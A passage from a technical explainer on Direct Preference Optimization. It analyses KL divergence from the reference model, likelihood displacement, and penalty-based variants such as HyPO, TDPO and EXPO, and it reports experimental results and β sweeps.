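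They also show that forward KL can be very large even when DPO's reward error is small on average over the reference model's responses. Suppose that all true rewards are equal, but DPO overestimates the reward of one response by 100, and the reference model gives that response a probability of 10⁻⁸. The response is so rare that the mean squared error is again only 0.0001. But at a β of 0.1, the overestimate multiplies the response's weight by $e^{1000}$, so the response ends up with almost all the probability. Forward KL is then about 980 nats and reverse KL about 18.

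### Why preferred responses become less likely

Moving to the third response required the preferred response to lose probability. Researchers often observe this, though it sounds like the opposite of what preference training should do. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records it in an unusually long run that trained GPT-2 Medium on the same 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for 1,000 epochs. The log-probabilities are averages over the 100 pairs.

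| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The difference between the preferred and rejected responses grew by 117 nats, but only because the rejected responses lost more (178 nats) than the preferred ones (61 nats). A small, old model trained a thousand times on the same 100 pairs is a poor guide to an ordinary run, though it shows that both responses can keep losing probability long after the model has learned to separate the pairs.

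Fisch and colleagues show how this can happen in the previous section's bag-of-words model, which gives each word its own score and multiplies the words' probabilities together. For example, the preferred response could be "the cat sat" and the rejected response "the cat ran", with a vocabulary of just these four words, all equally likely at the start. "The" and "cat" occur in both responses, so their scores cancel in the margin, and training can only raise the score of "sat" and lower that of "ran". As "sat" becomes more probable, "the" and "cat" become less probable, because the four probabilities must add up to one. The results below use a β of 0.1.

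| Margin | "the cat sat" | "the cat ran" | "sat sat sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 0.1 | 0.0214 | 0.0079 | 0.058 |
| 0.4 | 0.0086 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 | 0.96 |

At a margin of only 1, the model writes "sat sat sat" 96% of the time, and its reverse KL is 3.9 nats out of a possible 4.2. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that, when the preferred and rejected responses have equal length, probability moves towards texts that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. An upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls at every step, but the probability itself can rise at first, as it does in the table.

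A real language model can make "sat" more likely after "the cat" without making it more likely in every context. So the bag-of-words model exaggerates the damage, and its repetitive output doesn't mean that DPO will produce repetitive text.

### The forward-KL identity

A second explanation depends on where the reference model comes from. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start with the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses:

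$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This follows from the definition of forward KL. The right-hand side is zero when training begins and negative as soon as the two models differ, so any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's responses.

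Practitioners commonly create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the preference dataset. If the fine-tuned model reproduces their distribution, the preferred responses are typical samples from it, and their average implicit reward has to fall. Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, who trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, fit this account. When they began with supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries declined. Without it, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

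Song and colleagues object that preferred responses shouldn't follow the reference model's distribution. In the usual account of DPO, the reference model writes both responses in a pair, and the preferred ones are the better half. The identity has a weaker consequence in that case. If $\bar m$ is the average margin on fresh pairs from the reference model, then the average implicit reward of the preferred responses is

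$$\frac{\bar m}{2} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The preferred responses can become more likely on average. With an average margin of 1 and a β of 0.1, they become less likely on average only if the forward KL exceeds 5 nats. The policy that drops the rejected response in the three-response example also satisfies the identity, and there only the rejected response becomes less likely, while the preferred one becomes more likely.

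The identity also applies to new samples, not to the particular pairs in the training set, whose probabilities the policy can raise or lower separately. So it makes falling probabilities unsurprising after SFT on preferred responses, but not inevitable in general.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

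In their simplest experiment, each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. After a brief SFT stage, they trained on one prompt and one pair of tokens. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because variants such as lower-case "yes" took its place. Displacement also occurred with IPO, and in base models without SFT. It therefore requires neither an SFT stage nor the shared words of longer responses.

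Their explanation uses the vectors by which a model represents its output tokens. A DPO step on a pair of single tokens changes each token's score in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are fixed at (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), so the inner products are 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the score of "Yes" rises most. If "Yes" began with more probability than "Never", the probability of "No" falls.

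For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To calculate it, they add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of the score. Preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when it was low. Edit distance, which measures similarity in wording, did not predict the losses. This qualifies the lesson of the bag-of-words model, in which responses can be similar only in wording.

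Training two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Because the models wrote their own training responses, a mismatch between the data and the starting model cannot explain the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

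### When a falling probability is useful

A preferred response can be better than its rival and still not be very good. In that case a policy ought to move probability from both to something better. Song and colleagues argue that this is how DPO improves on its own training data, and they give an example with three responses and two features:

| | Features | Reward | Probability before training | Probability after training (β = 1) |
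|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| $y_2$ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| $y_3$ | (0, 1) | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

The reward here gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10. (The paper prints these weights the other way round, which would make $y_1$ the best response and invalidate the argument.) The data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and judges nearly always prefer $y_2$. Both the reward and the policy's scores are linear in the features, and $y_2$ lies halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$, so any advantage DPO learns for $y_2$ over $y_1$ also applies to $y_3$ over $y_2$. The probability of the preferred response, $y_2$, falls from 0.333 to 0.011, which is the right outcome because $y_3$ has the highest reward. Coverage in this setting requires only that the data span the features, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ do.

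A test of the idea used 100 synthetic responses described by 16 features, with 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, preferred responses lost probability, while the best response, which was not in the data, gained it. A second test removed the features and gave each of 500 responses its own independent parameter, with data on only half of them. The unseen responses again gained probability under DPO, but the gain was unrelated to their rewards, so it could go to bad responses as easily as to good ones.

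Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how the model generalises. In the table above, DPO would move just as much probability to $y_3$ if judges strongly disliked it, because the training data would be identical. Razin and colleagues agree that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has improved benchmark results. In their refusal experiment, however, many pairs contrasted two acceptable answers, so the direction from the worse answer to the better one had little to do with refusing.

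### Where the probability goes in practice

The log-probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO, but not always. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell across a test set, although the number of responses in some ranges of likelihood increased. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended, but a third output that was already likely after SFT also became more likely. A rise in the log-probability of preferred responses therefore doesn't prove that the probability of other text is unchanged.

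In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses became more probable early in training and less probable later, while the unseen responses became more probable. The effect was mildest when the starting model gave both responses in each pair a high probability.

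Yan and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in gradients. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the gradient for the preferred response vanishes. This asymmetry comes from taking gradients with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and both vanish as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, so suppressing one also suppresses the other.

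Some of the displaced probability may go to text that the model already favoured. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every response except the model's most confident one. If that response is also the reference model's favourite, the policy loses its variety while its reverse KL stays moderate. A policy that always gives the same response has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats if the reference model gives that response half the time, compared with 13.8 nats if the response's reference probability is 0.000001.

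Measuring the reverse KL requires samples from the policy. Song and colleagues sampled from policies trained with one pass of DPO through the Reddit summarisation data, with a β of 0.05, and measured a reverse KL of about 45 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 nats for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the policies had moved by at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token. These figures are large, though far from infinite, and they don't establish what kind of text the policies moved towards. For example, a policy that always wrote the same 53-token summary would have a reverse KL of 49 nats if the reference gave each token a probability of 0.4, even though none of the words would be unusual.

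## What does an explicit KL penalty add to DPO?

An explicit KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss that estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model and increases the loss accordingly. A reverse-KL penalty discourages the policy from generating text that the reference model rarely generates. A forward-KL penalty discourages the policy from lowering the probability of text that the reference model often generates, which can include rejected responses. Reverse KL also takes more compute to estimate, because it requires sampling new text from the policy throughout training.

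### Why reverse KL needs samples from the current policy

Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses. In principle, stored responses from the reference model could replace them, if each one counted in proportion to how much more often the policy writes it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

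This formula is exact, but estimating it from reference samples fails when the policy has moved far from the reference. In the previous section's example, one policy gave 99.9% of its probability to a response that the reference model writes once in a million times. A batch of 1,000 reference responses would not contain that response 99.9% of the time, and the estimated KL would then be about −0.006 nats. If the response appeared once, the estimate would jump to about 13,800 nats. The true value is 13.8 nats, which 1,000 samples from the policy would recover almost exactly.

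Samples from an earlier stage of training have the same weakness, since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The policy therefore has to keep generating text as it changes. PPO already does this, because it needs responses for the reward model to score, but for DPO it is extra computation.

### HyPO, step by step

Song and colleagues added a reverse-KL penalty to DPO and called the result hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), because it learns preferences from stored pairs and measures KL on fresh text. The inputs are the initial policy, the reference model, the preference dataset, a learning rate and a KL coefficient λ. Each training step works as follows:

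1. Draw a batch of stored preference pairs.
2. Compute the DPO loss on those pairs, with the usual coefficient β.
3. Draw prompts from the dataset and have the current policy write responses to them. Nobody labels or scores these responses.
4. Multiply each new response's log-probability by its log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while treating the log-ratio as a fixed number.
5. Add λ times the result to the DPO loss, and take one gradient step on the total.

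Written as a loss, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot \mathrm{sg}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where sg, the stop-gradient operation, keeps the value of what is inside it but gives it a gradient of zero.

The fourth step looks roundabout, since the log-ratio is already the quantity that reverse KL averages. But the gradient of a sampled log-ratio is just the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$, and over the policy's own samples this averages to zero, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. Minimising the sampled log-ratio directly would therefore add only noise. It would ignore the fact that a change in the weights also changes which responses the policy writes. The correct gradient takes this into account:

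$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The product with the stop-gradient has exactly this gradient. A sampled response with a log-ratio of +5 becomes less likely, and one with −2 becomes more likely. To reduce noise, Song and colleagues generate two responses per prompt and subtract the other response's log-ratio from each one's. This turns log-ratios of +5 and +1 into weights of +4 and −4 without changing the average gradient.

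In the three-response example, two policies had the same DPO loss at a margin of 10, although one had a reverse KL of 0.51 nats and the other 13.8. HyPO adds 0.51λ to the first policy's loss and 13.8λ to the second's, so the losses now differ. However, it doesn't limit the margin. Reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most 0.51λ to the loss, or about 0.00005 at the λ of 0.0001 that Song and colleagues used for summaries, so an infinite margin still minimises the loss in this example.

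The penalty also reacts late to new text. When the third response has a probability of 0.001, its log-ratio is already 6.9, but it appears in only one sample in a thousand. When its probability reaches 0.1, its log-ratio is 11.5 and it appears in one sample in ten.

### The bound for a bounded reward

As the previous section mentioned, Song and colleagues prove that the optimal RLHF policy has a reverse KL of at most $2R'/\beta$ if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The bound also covers a partly trained policy, provided that training has not made the penalised objective worse than it was at the start. The reference model has zero KL from itself, so such a policy satisfies

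$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta} \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

DPO has no such bound, because its reward is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. Bounding this reward for every possible response would already limit how far the policy can move from the reference, so the argument would be circular.

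HyPO's theoretical version therefore imposes the limit directly, minimising the DPO loss only over policies with a KL of at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues prove that this version has the same kind of performance guarantee as RLHF, and that the guarantee requires the reference model to cover only the policies within that limit. Nobody can search through all policies this way, and $R'$ is unknown, so the practical algorithm replaces the limit with a penalty and tunes its weight λ.

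A fixed KL penalty gives a much weaker guarantee than a limit on the KL. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't fall below zero, so if the total loss (the DPO loss plus λ times the KL) ends no higher than it started, the KL is at most 0.69/λ. With a λ of 0.0001, that bound is about 6,900 nats, so the case for HyPO as people would run it rests on empirical results.

### HyPO's results from 2024

The previous section gave the reverse KL of two DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained to summarise Reddit posts. They also trained the same two Pythia models with HyPO on the same dataset (TL;DR), again for one pass with a β of 0.05. GPT-4 judged the win rates on 600 validation examples. The table gives means over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

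| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% (2.5) | 0.16 (0.05) | 44.90 (1.29) |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% (2.39) | 0.37 (0.05) | 27.07 (2.34) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% (0.4) | 2.43 (0.10) | 68.95 (3.08) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% (1.89) | 2.51 (0.13) | 48.98 (4.23) |

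The penalty lowered the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. These reductions are large compared with the variation between seeds. The win-rate gain is clear for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is only about twice its standard error.

The penalty achieved this with a λ of only 0.0001, at which an 18-nat fall in KL lowers the total loss by about 0.002. If such a weak incentive can remove 40% of the KL, much of plain DPO's drift probably did little to reduce the DPO loss. This fits the earlier argument that the loss leaves the policy free to move probability outside the stored pairs.

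The bound explains little here. HyPO's summaries from the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 2.51 on average, so $R'$ must be at least that large and $2R'/\beta$ at least 100 nats. Plain DPO, at 69 nats, was already within the bound.

In a longer test, Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs and measured reverse KL on 300 validation examples. HyPO's KL stayed lower than DPO's as the extra epochs caused overfitting. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty still limits divergence from the reference model when training goes on too long.

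They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs for general chat. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often a judge model picks the model's answer over a baseline's, and its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| | Original model | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench average | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
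| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 25.3% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.91 | 73.62 | 73.84 |
| Average of five Open LLM Leaderboard tasks | 65.07 | 65.34 | 65.51 |

DPO improved the AlpacaEval scores but lowered the MT-Bench score, while HyPO left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged. The KL penalty may not explain all of this difference, because HyPO also had a length penalty in this experiment and DPO did not. The length penalty added 0.02 per token to the log-ratio, so a 300-token response was penalised as much for its length as for 6 nats of divergence. Both methods trained only the last four layers.

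The abstract says that HyPO preserves DPO's computation and memory efficiency. This is fair for memory, since HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but not for computation. The summarisation runs took 4 to 5 hours with HyPO and 1 to 2 with DPO, and the chat runs took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO. HyPO's win rate on the summaries also remained below PPO's published win rate.

The main gap in the evidence is that HyPO and DPO were not compared at equal KL. Both used the same β, and a larger β or stopping training earlier might also have lowered DPO's KL. The results show that HyPO improved on DPO at that setting, but not that an explicit penalty is better than a well-tuned implicit one.

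### Forward KL and likelihood terms

Penalties that need no new text from the policy are much cheaper. Forward KL is one of them, because

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

Minimising the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is the same as ordinary supervised training on the reference model's own responses, which can be generated before training. A common and simpler addition is a likelihood term, $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which raises the probability of the preferred responses. DPO already computes this log-probability, so the term adds almost no computation.

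The next table shows how these terms change when the policy changes in different ways. The reference model again gives the preferred response a probability of about 0.6 and the rejected response about 0.4. In the last two rows, 10% of the probability moves to some other text, and the probabilities of the two original responses shrink in proportion.

| Change to the policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | $-\log\pi(y_w)$ |
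|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Training almost eliminates the rejected response (margin 10, β = 0.1) | 0.51 | 39 | 0.00 |
| 10% moves to text with a reference log-probability of −14 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 10% moves to text with a reference log-probability of −500 | 49.7 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

Only reverse KL depends on how unlikely the new text was under the reference model. The other two depend on how much probability the original responses lost, so they give the same value whether that probability moved to a slightly unusual sentence or to gibberish. Forward KL reacts most strongly when the rejected response loses probability, which is often the aim of preference training.

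This strong reaction does have a use, because it can give the margin a finite optimum. Fisch and colleagues add forward KL to the DPO loss with a coefficient γ and call the method pessimistic DPO. To analyse it, they assume that the reference model wrote both responses in each pair, and use those responses as the sample for estimating forward KL. If the preferred response's probability stays fixed, the loss is then lowest where

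$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

When γ is a tenth of β, the best margin is 2.2, which corresponds to a gap of 22 nats if β is 0.1. Label smoothing of 10% gives the same gap for a pair labelled once.

The finite target depends heavily on that choice of sample. With the exact forward KL, the right-hand side would also contain the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. For a rejected response with a reference log-probability of −47, as in the first section's worked example, the best margin would then be about 49 and the gap about 490 nats. The protection comes from training directly on the stored responses. Exact forward KL barely protects any single long response, because the reference model almost never generates that exact text.

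A likelihood term on preferred responses alone instead penalises any fall in their probability. In the first section's worked example, both log-probabilities could fall by 10 nats without changing the DPO loss. With an α of 0.1, the likelihood term would raise the total loss by 1. But this term does not limit the margin, since eliminating the rejected response frees probability for the preferred one. It is also not minimised at the reference model, because it keeps falling as the preferred response's probability rises. Even so, such a term was enough to prevent the drop in refusals in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

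### Reward distillation

Fisch and colleagues also tried bringing back the reward model that DPO had removed. They train one on the preference pairs and use it to score both responses in each pair. If $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores and $m$ is the policy's margin on the same pair, the loss is

$$(m - \Delta r)^2.$$

If the reward model scores the first response 2 points higher, the target gap at a β of 0.1 is 20 nats. So a clear preference gets a larger target than a marginal one, whereas IPO gives every pair the same target. The extra work is training the reward model and scoring each stored response once. The policy generates nothing during training, the reward model can be larger than the policy, and the pairs need no human labels at this stage.

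Fisch and colleagues prove that the best policy under this loss also maximises the RLHF objective if the data cover every possible pair of responses. Without that coverage, the loss, like IPO's, does not determine where the rest of the probability goes.

Their pessimistic version addresses a different problem, which is that the reward model may be wrong. It takes a set of plausible reward models and looks for the policy whose advantage over the reference model is best in the worst case, after subtracting a reverse-KL penalty. Although the objective contains reverse KL, the solution involves forward KL. For any one reward model, the highest achievable value of the penalised advantage is

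$$\beta\log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

so the least favourable reward model is the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference in forward KL. This step requires the set to include averages of its members. If two reward models rank two responses in opposite orders, for example, the cautious choice may be to stay at the reference model, which is optimal for their average but for neither alone. In practice, the method adds a forward-KL term to the distillation loss.

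The main experiment tested whether these methods could withstand biased data. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the Reddit summaries and relabelled every pair with it, so they knew the true reward. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the relabelled data as a whole.

When shorter summaries won at least half the pairs, all the distillation methods earned significantly more oracle reward than DPO and IPO. The best of them used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The policy often matched the reward model whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's training data, which suggests that the ensemble worked by correcting the bias in the data. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run brought no gain. When longer summaries won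 more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from one reward model did best.

Pessimistic DPO, which adds forward KL without distillation, did no better than the distillation methods. The advantage on biased data therefore seems to come mainly from the reward model's scores rather than the KL term. The oracle and the distilled reward models all started from the same PaLM 2 model, which may have made the oracle's rewards easier to recover.

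The gains were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data when no bias was added. Against the SFT model, the ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons, the single distilled reward model 65.6% and DPO 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while the single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### Token-level KL in TDPO

A language model writes one token at a time, and the KL divergence between two models splits up in the same way:

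$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Each term compares the two models' next-token predictions given the text so far, $y_{<t}$. Summing over the vocabulary gives this comparison exactly, so only the prefixes $y_{<t}$ have to be sampled from the policy.

Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO), which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead compares the two models along the stored responses, using forward KL at each token. It sums these divergences over each response and puts β times the difference between the two sums inside the DPO loss. TDPO doesn't need to generate responses, but it must keep both models' predictions for the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas DPO needs only the probability of the token that occurs.

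In the first version of TDPO, the loss falls when divergence shrinks along the rejected response or grows along the preferred one. The second version applies a stop-gradient to the preferred response's summed divergence, so the loss no longer directly pushes it up. The first version uses the difference between the two responses' sums, so the divergence over any opening text they share cancels. If both responses are a single token, the two sums are identical and the loss is the same as DPO's.

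TDPO therefore covers more than DPO, because it accounts for every possible next token at each position in the stored text. It still doesn't measure the policy on text that only the trained policy would write. If the policy begins its answers with a phrase that never occurs in the data, TDPO measures the increased probability of the phrase's first token, but nothing after that token.

### EXPO and a different idea of the best policy

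*Explicit Preference Optimization* proposes a method, EXPO, that drops the implicit reward altogether. The first of its two losses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The preference term contains no reference model, and the second term equals the forward KL up to a constant. The reference model is used only to generate responses, which can be done beforehand, so the model need not be in memory during training.

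The two terms share a minimum when the reference model already reflects people's preferences. Suppose 70% of judges prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. EXPO leaves these probabilities unchanged at any λ. DPO starts with a margin of zero, which implies a 50% preference for A, so it moves further towards A. Its optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.84 when β is 1 and 0.9999 when β is 0.1. The paper proves that a broad family of losses, including those of DPO and IPO, cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without worsening it where the reference model is optimal.

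Whether this is a flaw depends on what the policy is for. EXPO defines the best policy as producing each response in proportion to how strongly people prefer it. RLHF is supposed to favour the better response, and a user who wants the best answer gains nothing from receiving the less popular one 30% of the time. The guarantee also holds only if the data show the 70% preference rate. With one label per pair, EXPO's preference term, like the DPO loss, is lowest when the rejected response has zero probability.

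EXPO's second loss uses a squared error to pull the preferred response's share of the pair's probability, $\pi(y_w)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$, towards an average, weighted by λ, of the reference model's share and 1. If the reference share is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.7. This loss needs no extra samples, but it contains no KL term, and the policy can meet the target while both responses lose almost all their probability.

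In synthetic tests with three responses, EXPO recovered the true preference distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data also won more GPT-4-judged comparisons with either EXPO loss than with DPO or IPO. EXPO changed both the preference term and the penalty, so this result does not separate their effects.

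### Using measured drift to slow training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use HyPO's idea of unlabelled samples in their method, ComPO, which has no preference loss to which a penalty could be added. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output-layer weights, checks whether each change makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and combines the results into an update. They apply it to pairs whose two responses differ by at most 3 nats in log-probability under the reference model.

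In the theoretical version, the algorithm accepts an update only if the new policy's exact reverse KL stays below a limit. Chen and colleagues prove that every policy along the way then respects the limit, and that its shortfall on the penalised objective depends on coverage only within that distance. The practical version samples responses from the current policy, divides each log-ratio by the response's length and averages the results to get $\hat d$. It then shrinks the step size γ to

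$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\rho\max(\hat d-\tau_p,\,0)}.$$

If ρ is 1, for example, the step halves when $\hat d$ exceeds the threshold $\tau_p$ by 1. Reducing the step slows further movement but never pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Chen and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover this reduction.

Chen and colleagues started from three models trained with DPO and applied ComPO to each, once without the damping and once with it. The damped version had the higher win rate on every reported measure:

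| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.20% → 17.43% | 30.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.35% → 12.70% | 11.9% → 12.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 40.00% → 42.07% | 57.7% → 63.3% |

Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts on which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. The figures for the damped method are not averages over repeated runs. In repeated runs of the undamped method on a Mistral model, the length-controlled score had a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1 point. The gain for Llama could therefore be chance, while the Arena-Hard gain for Gemma is harder to attribute to chance. The win rates don't show whether the damping reduced the KL, and a smaller fixed step size might have produced some of the same improvement without any new samples.

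## How strong should the pull towards the reference model be?

Changing β is the simplest way to adjust how strongly DPO pulls the policy towards the reference model, and it needs no extra samples or loss terms. In most published experiments, a value well below the original default of 0.1 works best, but quality drops sharply if β goes much lower than the best value. β also affects how fast the policy learns, so a smaller β doesn't always produce a larger KL divergence.

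### A sweep over β

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by different language models and scored by GPT-4. In each pair, the preferred response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was chosen at random from the other three. They trained the models for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They later repeated the sweep on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

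The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as both the judge and the baseline.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | degenerate |

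All three models did best at a β of 0.01 or 0.02. For Tulu, halving β from its best value made the model worse than it had been before DPO, and halving it again broke the model.

The benchmark has 804 prompts, so the sampling error on a score near 10 is roughly one point. Tulu's peak is therefore not clearly above its score at β = 0.1, and the difference between Mistral's two best scores is within sampling error. The collapse at small β is much too large to be sampling error.

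### Extreme changes in a few tokens

A smaller β allows a larger change in the log-probability of a whole response, but it doesn't control how that change is spread over the tokens. A change of 60 nats could be 0.2 nats on each of 300 tokens or 10 nats on each of six. Liu and colleagues measured this spread by averaging, for each token in the Mistral model's vocabulary, the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

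Tokens generally became less likely, and a small fraction changed drastically. This fraction grew as β shrank. A fall of 10 nats in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

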